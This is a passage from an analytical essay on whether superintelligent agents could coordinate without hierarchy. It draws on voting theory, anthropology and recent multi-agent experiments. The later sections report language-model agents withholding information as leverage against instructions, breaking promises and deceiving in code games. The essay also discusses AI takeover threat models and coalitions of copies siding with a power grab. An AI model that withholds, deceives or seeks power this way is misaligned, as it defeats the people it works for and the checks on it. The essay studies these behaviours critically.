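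*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) covers rules that use ranked ballots and chance to choose among at least three options. It proves that if such a rule never rewards lying and never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option, it must be equivalent to choosing a dictator at random. This can give everyone a chance of being chosen, but the person chosen has no need to compromise.

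Members who don't need to guard against lying can use lotteries more flexibly. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery would beat it in an average majority comparison. In the star example, each option gets a probability of one third, so the agents don't have to break the cycle arbitrarily. If one option beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 1.

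Some methods for training language models now aim at this kind of result. According to Halpern and colleagues, under a standard model of how people choose, maximal lotteries offer essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee of total welfare when each person supplies one anonymous comparison. But the losers must still accept the draw, as with Powell's lottery for the shrine.

### Who sets the agenda?

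Majority voting is even less stable when members are dividing something. Suppose three agents share 100 units equally. Agents 1 and 2 can vote to take 50 each and leave agent 3 with nothing. Agent 3 can then propose that agent 1 get 60 and agent 3 get 40, which both prefer, and this leaves agent 2 with nothing. No division is stable, because whenever one agent has something, the other two can vote to take it and share it.

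In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group is both able and willing to overturn. Here the core is empty. According to *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, games where a coalition wins either everything or nothing have an empty core unless somebody has a veto. If some members have a veto, the others get nothing in any stable division. In one example, four parties divide $100 million and no coalition is large enough to win without both A and B, so the only stable divisions give all the money to those two.

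Members can still reach decisions when the core is empty. Human legislatures pass budgets, partly because their procedures limit what members can propose and when voting ends. But whoever controls those procedures can gain a great deal of power. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when options differ in several respects, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. A carefully chosen agenda can even end at an option that everyone likes less than some alternative.

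Suppose a chair and three members share 100 units equally. The chair can't vote but makes all the proposals, and a proposal passes if two members support it.

| | Chair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| After one vote | 48 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| After two votes | 72 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| After three votes | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each proposal gives two members more than they had just before it. After three votes, the chair has nearly everything.

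*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proved that being intelligent enough to see where this is going doesn't protect members if the chair can adapt each proposal to the last result and everyone knows when voting will end. In the example, members 1 and 2 can see that if they reject the first proposal, the chair will still have two votes left, enough to reach the division in the third row, which gives them only 1 and 0. They therefore accept a path that gives them 2 and 1.

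The chair can take everything, or nearly everything, in three votes under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. The chair can also gain this power over other kinds of decision by combining them with payments. A community without a hierarchy of command could therefore still let one member take almost all its wealth.

The chair's power over the agenda has limits. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that when members prefer policies closer to their own ideal, plausible agendas tend to end near the centre of the group's views. Ali and colleagues note that the chair has much less power without a deadline, because members can always reconsider. Taking turns to make proposals is a less reliable remedy, because in one earlier model they describe, whoever proposes last is effectively a dictator. Drawing lots for the last turn would at least give everyone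 the same chance.

Binding promises could help more than foresight. The three members could commit in advance to reject any division that gives one of them less than 25, and the chair could then gain nothing. But two of them could commit to sharing everything and leaving the third nothing. Unless all three commit together, the advantage might pass from whoever controls the agenda to whichever pair commits first. A program could also run the agenda by fixed rules, but members would still have to agree on who writes the program.

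### Whose business is it?

A community could make fewer collective decisions by leaving some matters to individuals. But Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even very limited individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences.

His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned for obscenity. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

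If people can decide what they read, the outcome where nobody reads the book should rank above the one where Prude reads it, because Prude would choose not to read it. Lewd reading it should rank above nobody reading it, because Lewd would choose to read it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. These rankings form another cycle, according to the economics website Econlib.

Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. But once Lewd had given it up, Prude would rather not read it, so the agreement would have to be binding. Superintelligent agents might be able to make a binding agreement, but only by checking what Prude did in private, which would take away some of the freedom his right was meant to protect. The community could instead require unanimous support for a code of rights and then accept whatever people do within it, even when everyone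 involved would have preferred something else.

Abundance wouldn't solve the problem either, because each man cares about what the other does.

### Payments, vetoes and exit

Members who gain from a decision could pay those who lose, which would make more proposals acceptable to everyone. But losers would have a reason to exaggerate any losses that others couldn't verify, much like the traders in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Allowing payments also lets majorities take them from minorities and gives a chair more ways to buy votes.

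Requiring unanimity would protect everyone from this, and it is also connected to Arrow's theorem. Gibbard relaxed one of Arrow's conditions, so that a rule may treat A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, without treating A and C as tied. He found that the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies, in which each member of some group can veto any collective preference. In a community of equals, that group would have to include everybody, so each person would have a veto.

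A rule that gives everyone a veto favours members who like things as they are, and it lets anyone demand large concessions in return for agreeing. It also works badly in large groups. If each member independently has a 0.1 percent chance of blocking a proposal, it passes about 37 percent of the time with 1,000 members, but only about once in 22,000 attempts with 10,000 members. Superintelligent agents might find proposals with fewer objectors, but a single member with unusual values could still stop any decision.

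Members who can leave have less need for a veto. In the example with the chair, suppose each member could leave with 20 units. Any member offered less than 20 would leave, so the chair could keep at most 40. The Culture's Peace faction left in this way when it lost the vote on the Idiran war.

Leaving requires somewhere to go and a way to survive there, and it doesn't settle disputes about rules that some members want to apply everywhere. It also gives the most influence to those who can most easily live alone. A superintelligence with its own ship and factories could credibly threaten to leave, but humans who depended on it for food and energy could not, even if they had the same number of votes.

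## Why do hierarchies form, and would the causes persist?

Almost every large human community has had people who could give orders, however much it relied on voting or on members' freedom to leave. In *The evolution of hierarchy*, the complexity scientist Peter Turchin calls a society of a million people without hierarchy a "pipe dream", although he thinks societies have become much less despotic over time. He may be right about humans, but whether superintelligent agents would also need hierarchy depends on why humans developed it.

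### The cost of coordination

A group of n equals who all deal directly with one another needs n(n − 1)/2 links. A tree, in which everyone except the person at the top reports to one superior, needs only n − 1. For ten members, that means 45 links among equals and 9 in a tree. For 1,000 members, it means 499,500 and 999. If every linked pair had to talk for one minute a day, each of the 1,000 equals would spend almost 17 hours a day talking. In a tree where each superior has ten subordinates, nobody would need more than 11 minutes.

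This explains why large groups need a hub, but the hub doesn't have to be a boss. A thousand members could each post what they know on a shared noticeboard, which takes 1,000 links and puts nobody in charge. Superintelligent agents might also manage far more direct contact. If they talked a thousand times faster than humans, each could deal with almost a million others in the same 17 hours, provided they didn't also have a thousand times as much to discuss.

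The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why so many people take orders from an employer when they could sell their work job by job. He answered that using a market has costs, because someone has to find a partner, learn the price and negotiate a contract for every job. An employer avoids much of this with a single contract in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Coase expected a firm to grow until organizing one more task inside it cost as much as buying the same thing on the market. He expected inventions like the telephone to enlarge firms, because managers could then direct people farther away. Superintelligence would presumably make both organizing work and buying it cheaper, so we can't tell from the theory whether firms would grow or shrink.

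Oliver Williamson, who developed this theory from the 1970s onwards, put more weight on broken promises. Suppose a supplier could spend 60 on a machine that makes parts for only one customer, and the parts are worth 100 to that customer. At a price of 80, each would gain 20. But once the supplier has paid for the machine, the customer can threaten to walk away unless they split the 100 evenly. The supplier would then get 50 and lose 10. Expecting this, it doesn't buy the machine. If one company owned both businesses, a manager could tell staff to make the parts.

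A contract could fix the price in advance, but Williamson thought that people can't foresee everything a contract should cover, and that some will exploit the gaps. This is another commitment problem, so agents that could verify each other's promises would have much less need for a manager, although they would still have to settle cases nobody had foreseen.

Hierarchy can also reduce how much people need to learn. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models firms in which workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the harder ones to specialists. Suppose 100 workers each face one problem a day, and five of those problems are unusual. If one specialist can solve five problems a day, nobody else has to learn how to solve the unusual ones.

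If asking specialists for help becomes easier, workers have less reason to learn and each specialist can serve more of them. If learning becomes easier, workers can solve more problems on their own. Nicholas Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found signs of both effects in a 2014 study of American and European manufacturers. Software that gave people better information was associated with more autonomy for workers and plant managers, while better internal networks were associated with less. Easier communication by itself may therefore extend central control more than it flattens an organization.

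Agents that could copy one another's knowledge would have less need for specialists. But a large mind may take far more resources to run than a small one, so small minds might still send it their hardest problems. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* that such arrangements let the most skilled spread their knowledge through large teams. Small minds could ask for advice without having to obey orders, but if a million of them relied on one mind for answers, it could gain a lot of power over them by threatening to stop answering.

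### Why followers accept leaders

Leaders usually take more than an equal share, and the first ones had no armies to make anyone obey. *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) simulates how people might have accepted leaders voluntarily around the time farming began. Each group tries to produce a surplus, for example by building an irrigation system. A group's chance of success falls as it grows, but more slowly if it has a leader, who keeps part of the surplus. People who receive more of the surplus have more children, who usually inherit their parents' attitude to leaders.

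In one set of simulations, a group of 20 would succeed about 14 percent of the time without a leader and 82 percent with one. Followers therefore gained even if the leader kept four fifths of the surplus. Leaders spread through the population, and groups grew from about 40 members to about 80. The larger groups crowded out leaderless people on the same land, which made it hard to go back to living without leaders.

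Followers' main protection was the ability to leave. When they could move safely, leaders who kept too much lost followers, so leaders came to share a large part of the surplus. When a fifth of those who moved died on the way, leaders kept much more. Powers and Lehmann compare this with Peru, where early states arose in narrow farming valleys that were hard to leave, and the Amazon basin, where land was open and states formed more slowly. Powers made the same point about democracies in Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy*, saying that leaders who are easy to remove rarely become despots.

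Superintelligent agents might have no reason to accept a leader, because equals who coordinate nearly as well on their own would gain little from one. In another set of simulations, a group of 20 would succeed 67 percent of the time without a leader and 82 percent with one. When the leader kept more than about 18 percent of the surplus, followers were worse off than without a leader, and hierarchy did not spread.

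In *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, Perret, Hart and Powers (2020) studied what leaders contribute by simulating groups that talked until they agreed. In each discussion, one member addressed 30 others, who each moved some way towards the speaker's opinion. Leaders were more talkative, persuasive and stubborn than other members, but knew no more. Groups with one leader agreed much faster than groups of equals, and the advantage was greater in larger groups. When the groups competed over many generations, most members evolved to be followers, even though leaders steered decisions towards their own interests and so took a larger share.

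Hierarchy disappeared in these simulations when each speaker could reach more listeners, and it didn't develop when delays did little harm. It also collapsed when leaders took so much that everyone evolved to be a leader. Superintelligent agents could probably address everybody at once, which would make hierarchy less likely, but they might also face rivals that act within milliseconds, so delays could be harmful enough to favour hierarchy.

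Part of the leaders' advantage comes from a questionable assumption that equals barely influence each other. Perret and colleagues compared groups using values under which a leader moves a follower halfway towards the leader's view in one discussion, while one follower moves another by only 1 percent of the distance between them. Honest agents that could show each other their evidence should be able to move each other much further.

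### Inequality in ancient houses

If hierarchy grows with the size of a society, archaeologists should find traces of it, such as differences in house size. Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, collected the sizes of 47,019 homes at 1,173 sites and calculated a Gini coefficient for each site. The coefficient is 0 if all homes are the same size and approaches 1 if one home takes up nearly all the space. It would be 0.4 in a town where a tenth of the homes shared half the floor area equally and the rest shared the other half equally.

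| Years since farming became common locally | Sites | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0–1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500–3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000–4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

For about 1,500 years, farming produced little inequality. Villages that belonged to no larger system kept a Gini coefficient of about 0.25 even after they took up farming. Inequality rose mainly in the towns and capitals at the top of a settlement hierarchy, and where good land had become scarcer than labour. Kohler and colleagues infer that some households took better advantage of the opportunities in large settlements than others, and that leaving small communities broke the face-to-face ties that had kept people roughly equal.

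The table mixes different regions in different periods, and the researchers used whatever data they could get, so it is only a rough guide. Some places had no upward trend. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* reports an average of 0.21 for early prehistoric sites in that region and 0.20 for late ones.

The finding about land is a bad sign for equality among superintelligent agents. If agents can copy themselves, labour will be plentiful, and matter, energy and computing hardware will be scarce. Whoever owns these resources could then demand a large share of what others produce with them.

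Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, used the same collection of houses to ask whether large societies have to be unequal. At sites with at least 50 measured homes, the number of levels in the settlement hierarchy accounted for 27 percent of the variation in inequality. Adding a measure of how concentrated decision-making power was raised the figure to 42 percent. Of the 29 leading centres they identified with collective government and at least three levels of settlement, counting their own, only two were more unequal than they would have expected under an autocrat. Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in Pakistan were among the more equal. Experts classified the governments partly by their architecture, which may exaggerate the link with house size, but the examples suggest that government makes a real difference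 to inequality.

Inequality was highest in regions with metals and herd animals. Rulers could monopolize these, along with trade routes, without relying heavily on anyone's labour, whereas collective governments depended mainly on their people's work. A large AI workforce would be an extreme case of such a resource, since its owner might not need human labour at all.

Inequality can also grow because the most productive improve the fastest. Suppose one household produces twice as much as another. If both improve by 2 percent a year, the ratio stays the same. If the richer one improves by 3 percent and the poorer by 1 percent, the richer one produces 14 times as much after a century. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* concludes that the most reliable way to share growth in the past was to have institutions that weakened the link between how productive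 people were and how fast they improved. This link could be much stronger for AI systems that use their abilities to improve themselves.

### Officials who become rulers

Even an organization that sets out to be equal can end up with rulers. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because they were more committed to democracy than almost anyone. He found that a small group of officials ran them anyway, and he called this the "iron law of oligarchy". A mass party needs full-time officials, since most members have neither the time nor the knowledge to run it. The officials become better at politics than the members, control the party's newspapers and money, and help choose their own successors. In time they care more about protecting the organization and their jobs than about the party's original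 aims.

Abolishing formal offices may not end hierarchy. *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s by the American activist and political scientist Jo Freeman, describes women's liberation groups that rejected leaders. Friends talked between meetings and arrived with their minds made up. Other members couldn't follow how the group reached its decisions, and they couldn't vote anyone out because nobody held an office. Freeman recommended that groups openly choose who does each job, rotate the jobs, and give everyone the same information.

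The iron law has exceptions. The International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, had two parties that regularly replaced each other in office. Seymour Martin Lipset and colleagues, in *Union Democracy* (1956), credited this partly to the printers' many clubs and strong local branches, which gave the opposition a base that the leadership didn't control. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices by lot for a year at a time. But the tendency is common even where anyone can join. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill studied 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, and found in 2014 that early leaders tended to tighten their control as a wiki grew.

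Superintelligence would weaken the causes Michels identified. Officials would find it hard to hide information from members who could read every document, and members who could do any official's job wouldn't need to keep the same officials. But the problem Freeman described could get worse, because a few agents might settle a question among themselves in microseconds, using messages the rest couldn't read.

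### Taking by force

Hierarchies can also form when they benefit only the strong. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein modeled an economy without property, where stronger agents take what they like from weaker ones. Suppose A is stronger than B, B is stronger than C, and there are ten units of fuel. A can use at most five units, B four and C three. A takes five, B takes four, and C gets the remaining one. This is an equilibrium because nobody wants anything that a weaker agent has.

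Everyone in the jungle knows who would win a fight, so nobody fights, and nobody gives orders. The jungle therefore has neither costly conflict nor a hierarchy of command, as defined above. But C gets only what the others leave, and if A could use ten units, B and C would get nothing.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) models an AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources. In the model, the AI takes everything. But Gans argues that an AI might choose not to become that strong. If it could gain power only by building a second AI that specializes in gaining power, it would face the same danger from the second AI that humans face from it, so it would not build one. The argument fails if an AI can strengthen itself directly or give the second AI exactly its own goals, and a superintelligence might be able to do either.

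The jungle model is so harsh partly because it assumes that taking things uses no resources. In reality, a weak agent can often keep something that would take more resources to seize than it is worth. Distance also protects weak agents, at least until the good places fill up. In *The economics of early inequality*, Dow and Reed (2023) argue that inequality first arose between places, as populations grew and groups on the best sites used force to keep others out. Superintelligent agents that reached the richest nearby stars first could keep latecomers out in the same way.

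### Keeping down would-be rulers

The jungle model also rules out coalitions, the main defence weak humans have had against strong ones. Apes generally live under dominant individuals, but many human foragers live in small bands where nobody can give orders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that some foragers want to dominate as much as anyone else does, but the rest of the band join forces to stop them. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* lists their methods as ridicule, ostracism, shunning, exile and execution. Boehm called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group as a whole dominates anyone who tries to lead it. The equality mostly holds among male hunters and does not always extend to the rest of the band.

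Intelligence may have helped make this possible. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* suggests that greater cognitive ability let humans notice more conflicts, remember them longer and hold together larger coalitions. This is some of the best evidence that greater intelligence can reduce hierarchy. But hierarchy later returned, as under the pharaohs, without humans becoming less intelligent. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) links such changes to technologies like food storage, which let one person control large amounts of resources.

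Some societies have switched hierarchy on and off. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow collected examples in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). During summer bison hunts on the North American plains, the Cheyenne and Lakota had a police force that could whip people or destroy their property for endangering the hunt. This hierarchy served an urgent purpose, and the police lost these powers when the season ended. Different groups took turns at the job, so people who gave orders one year could expect to obey them the next.

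Graeber and Wengrow therefore ask how so many societies later got stuck with permanent rulers. They emphasize choice, and their cases show that people had more of it than older theories allowed. But inequality rose under similar conditions on several continents, which suggests that choosing equality became harder as societies grew.

The kibbutzim, collective communities in Israel, are a modern test of how long people can keep choosing equality. From 1910 onwards, their members owned property in common, shared income equally, voted in general assemblies and rotated management jobs. Many kibbutzim fell heavily into debt in the 1980s, and most have since given up equal pay. The economist Ran Abramitzky, in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), found that educated and skilled members were more likely to leave, and that richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep full equality.

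Suppose members produce 100 on average and share it equally, so each receives 100. A member who could earn 150 elsewhere loses 50 by staying. The member may still stay if leaving means giving up a share of the common houses and farmland worth more than 50. This is one reason common wealth helped preserve equal sharing. When that wealth shrinks, the most productive members leave first, which lowers the average and gives others a reason to leave.

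When members can leave easily, leaders are thus restrained, but equal sharing is harder. Superintelligent agents could make a binding promise to share equally before they knew who would be most productive. But they would then lose the easy exit that protects followers from a bad leader. The kibbutzim also show that a community can give up equal pay without giving up equal authority, since many that now pay members differently still elect their managers.

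### Rules without a ruler

People can enforce rules on one another without a standing ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, and explained in *Governing the Commons* (1990) why many of them avoid overuse. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers drew lots each September to assign a list of fishing spots. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Cheating was hard to hide because a fisher who took the wrong spot would meet the one whose turn it was, who had good reason to defend it.

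Members of successful communities also knew who was entitled to use the resource and could help change the rules. The people who checked for cheating were users or answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and members could settle disputes cheaply. Larger systems had layers of rules, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Superintelligent agents would find most of this easy, and programs could do much of the checking. But Ostrom's communities ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, and most lived within a state that recognized their rights or at least kept armed outsiders away. None had to control a member who was stronger than all the others.

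Daniel Deudney examines this problem between states in *Bounding Power* (2007). He treats both anarchy and hierarchy as dangers and describes a third arrangement, negarchy, in which members bind one another so that none can dominate. His main example is the United States from its founding to the Civil War. The states gave a union enough power to keep peace among them and defend them against outsiders. State militias, armed citizens and divided offices prevented the union from ruling them by force.

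The arrangement lasted about 80 years and then collapsed in a war over slavery that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. It did nothing to protect the millions of people its members enslaved. A union of superintelligent agents could likewise keep its members from attacking each other and leave humans with no protection.

Whether such an arrangement counts as life without hierarchy depends on what is wrong with hierarchy. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives without having to respect their interests. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could give one at any time. A law that citizens can contest and change does not dominate them in this way, even if it constantly interferes with them.

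By Pettit's test, a program that enforces limits on copying would not dominate a community's members if they could all challenge its decisions and replace it. The Minds in Banks's Culture would dominate the humans however well they treated them, because the humans could do nothing if that treatment stopped. The jungle also fails the test, because C is at the mercy of A and B even though neither gives orders. Some forms of authority pass, so a community might reasonably accept a hierarchy of command and aim instead to ensure that nobody is at another's mercy.

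### Could AIs restrain one another?

Superintelligent agents could in some ways be better than foragers at joining together to stop a bully. They could watch each other constantly, agree in advance on how to respond to a power grab, and bind themselves to take part in the response. Binding themselves matters because each member of a coalition would rather let the others take the risk of confronting a bully.

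Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will lead companies and armed forces to adopt whichever AI agents perform best, and that these will tend to seek power and have weak constraints. An agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. A coalition could counter this by punishing such behaviour, as foraging bands do with ridicule and exile, but only if it could detect the behaviour. The coalition might also fail if most of its members were copies of one system, since they might all side with a copy that tried to take over.

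A coalition strong enough to stop any single member could also oppress a minority. The plains societies reduced this danger by passing police powers from group to group and ending them with the season. Agents could similarly choose enforcers by lot for short terms, as long as the enforcers could not use their term to become too strong to remove.

Foragers could also rely on no hunter becoming stronger than the rest of the band combined, but AI systems may not have that assurance. Suppose ten agents start out equally strong and their strengths add up when they join forces. One then grows stronger by 10 percent a month and the others by 5 percent. The other nine could together overpower it for almost four years. If it doubled in strength every month instead, they would have less than four months.

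## What do today's AI agents do when they must cooperate?

Researchers can test some of these ideas on AI agents that already exist. Most such agents run on language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of human text. None of these agents is superintelligent, so their failures don't show that a superintelligence would fail in the same way. Their successes can also mislead, because a model trained on many accounts of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of village councils may simply imitate those accounts. The experiments are more useful for finding out whether cooperation improves as models become more capable, and what else it depends on.

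### Sharing information for free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which no agent had a reason not to cooperate. Ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds. They started with different pieces of information, 100 in all, and each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. A public list showed which agent held each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent was told to maximize the group's total revenue, although it earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted itself.

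A simple program completed 204 tasks on average by always asking for what it needed, sending what others asked for and submitting finished tasks immediately. The table shows each model's result as a percentage of that.

| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes all requests | Software answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
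| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The researchers measured capability by how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models. The correlation between capability and performance in the ordinary game was only 0.16. With eight models, a correlation would have to be above 0.7 to be statistically significant, so capability could still matter. But o3 completed only a third as many tasks as o3-mini, although it is more capable.

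The last two columns separate unwillingness from incompetence. When software requested every missing piece, agents mainly had to decide whether to send what others asked for, and o3 still reached only 15 percent. When software answered every request, agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, and o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the work but did not share. Gemini-2.5-Flash was more willing to share but worse at doing the work.

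The agents' private notes support this reading. About 39 percent of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the agents had nothing to bargain over. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. The model answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game but did much worse when software made the requests, so it may have struggled with the number of requests.

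When Yadav and colleagues paid the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece it shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the maximum, and GPT-5-mini's rose by three quarters. Spelling out the best policy also helped, doubling GPT-5-mini's output. A community of equals could adopt such remedies without a ruler, but its members would first have to notice the problem and agree on what to do.

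### Do newer models cooperate better?

More capable models seem to cooperate better. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared how well eleven models did alone and in groups. When they had to coordinate, the weakest models lost about half of their solo success, and the strongest also lost some, but less. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical surroundings, models that did well alone also tended to do well in pairs, although one family, InternVL3.5, did well alone and poorly with a partner.

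Cooperation was still far from reliable. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four models on long group tasks, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52 percent. Tasks that involved trading or close coordination were among the hardest. Sending more messages did not guarantee success, as GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many as Gemini 3 Flash and completed only 36 percent of the tasks.

Today's AI agents cooperate much more with some partners than with others. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 each cooperated a little over half the time overall. On average, they cooperated 91 percent of the time with partners that played generously and 18 percent with partners that played extortionately. This is a sensible way to avoid exploitation, but it lets a few bad partners do a lot of damage.

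*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested groups of six AI agents in a collective-risk dilemma, in which everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always succeeded, but only 37 percent did when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents also always succeeded, even when one member was replaced by a Qwen agent. Groups with five Qwen agents and one Haiku agent succeeded 23 percent of the time. A civilization whose agents came from different developers could therefore fail to cooperate even if each developer's agents cooperated well among themselves.

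### Contracts between agents

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do better when they can make binding commitments. Two copies of a model cross a four-by-four board. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and one player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left. Players can promise to supply chips for some of each other's steps, but they can break those promises.

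The six models broke these promises 32 percent of the time on average, with rates from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have been accidents, because a player that had run out of the right chips couldn't keep its promise.

The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into code and the game enforced it automatically. In a second version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the other model decided at each move whether it applied. On boards where both players needed help, the results were:

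| Type of contract | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Ordinary language | 46% |
| Code | 79% |

Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract. They covered about as many steps as the coded ones, an average of 2.6 when the two players needed four in total. But players with these contracts made fewer further deals, and when they rejected one, they nearly always cited the contract as a reason.

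On other boards, one player could reach the goal alone and score 70, while the other would get nothing without help. Suppose the weak player needs help with one step and offers to help with three of the strong player's steps in return. If the strong player finds a route that uses this offer, it scores 80 and the weak player scores 60. Without contracts, no model found a deal on these boards that left both players better off than playing alone.

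Coded contracts raised the weak player's average score by 68 percent on these boards but did not significantly raise the strong player's. In about half the games, the two players agreed to pay for the same number of each other's steps, even though one of them hardly needed the other. When Wyse and colleagues let players contract over points instead of steps, the deals were much less equal. In 39 percent of games on these boards, only one player agreed to give the other any points.

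These results support the idea that binding promises help, and they show that a contract's form can affect who benefits. But the game enforced the coded contracts, and neither player could tamper with it. Superintelligent agents would have to build an equally trustworthy way to enforce their own. A more intelligent player in the strong position might also have demanded a much larger share.

### Reading each other's code

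Language models can already play a version of the game behind program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that read each other. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, but an error rate of one in eight would be far too high for decisions about war. Its accuracy fell only to 84 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones, so it wasn't just recognizing well-known strategies by name.

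The researchers then had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on the model Kimi-K2, and they could rewrite their programs after each of ten matches. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when useful. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon stopped relying on reading code and wrote simpler programs that repaid cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

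Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if successful kinds became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players moved around a grid collecting coins and could hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour, agents that simply maximized their score took over. Readable code therefore made honest cooperation possible but did not guarantee it, much as the commitment folk theorem would suggest. The coin game may be the better guide to unfamiliar situations, because the models' training data contain much about good strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

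### Do hierarchies form by themselves?

In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) simulated agents that started out nearly alike and followed simple rules, without language models. The agents gathered food in groups of three, with one member acting as speaker, and had children whose abilities could mutate slightly. When mutations were typically about 1 percent of average ability, the population reliably developed a stable hierarchy, in which influence flowed consistently from some agents to others. When mutations were a tenth of that size or smaller, no stable hierarchy formed.

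But the rules favoured hierarchy from the start. Abler agents were more likely to become speakers, received more food and had more children, who inherited most of their ability from the abler parent. The model so shows how tiny differences can grow when success brings more success. Superintelligent agents that made exact copies of themselves might avoid this, since they would resemble the population with almost no mutation.

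Language models produced a milder kind of inequality in a simulated village. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 agents for 30 rounds. In each round, the agents formed communities, discussed who should do what, made proposals and then individually chose their work. They couldn't vote or enforce anything, but some still had much more influence than others, mainly those that made the most proposals. Wealth and elaborate speeches made no clear difference.

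Part of this result follows from how Ji and colleagues measured influence. They compared an agent's proposals with what the others then did, so an agent that proposed nothing to others scored zero by definition. They also built in much of the village's social structure. Twelve agents belonged to two clans of six, and each community pooled its goods and shared them out according to members' preferences. Every agent went through separate steps for emotion, moral judgement and social identity before deciding what to do. When the researchers removed these steps, average influence fell by 39 to 70 percent, depending on the model. Still, the village shows how agents can shape a group's decisions by making proposals, without any power to give orders.

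In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents that chatted with one another and with humans also took on unequal roles that nobody had assigned. One received the most messages, another contacted the others most often, and a third stayed on the edge of the group. These were differences in attention, and no agent commanded the others.

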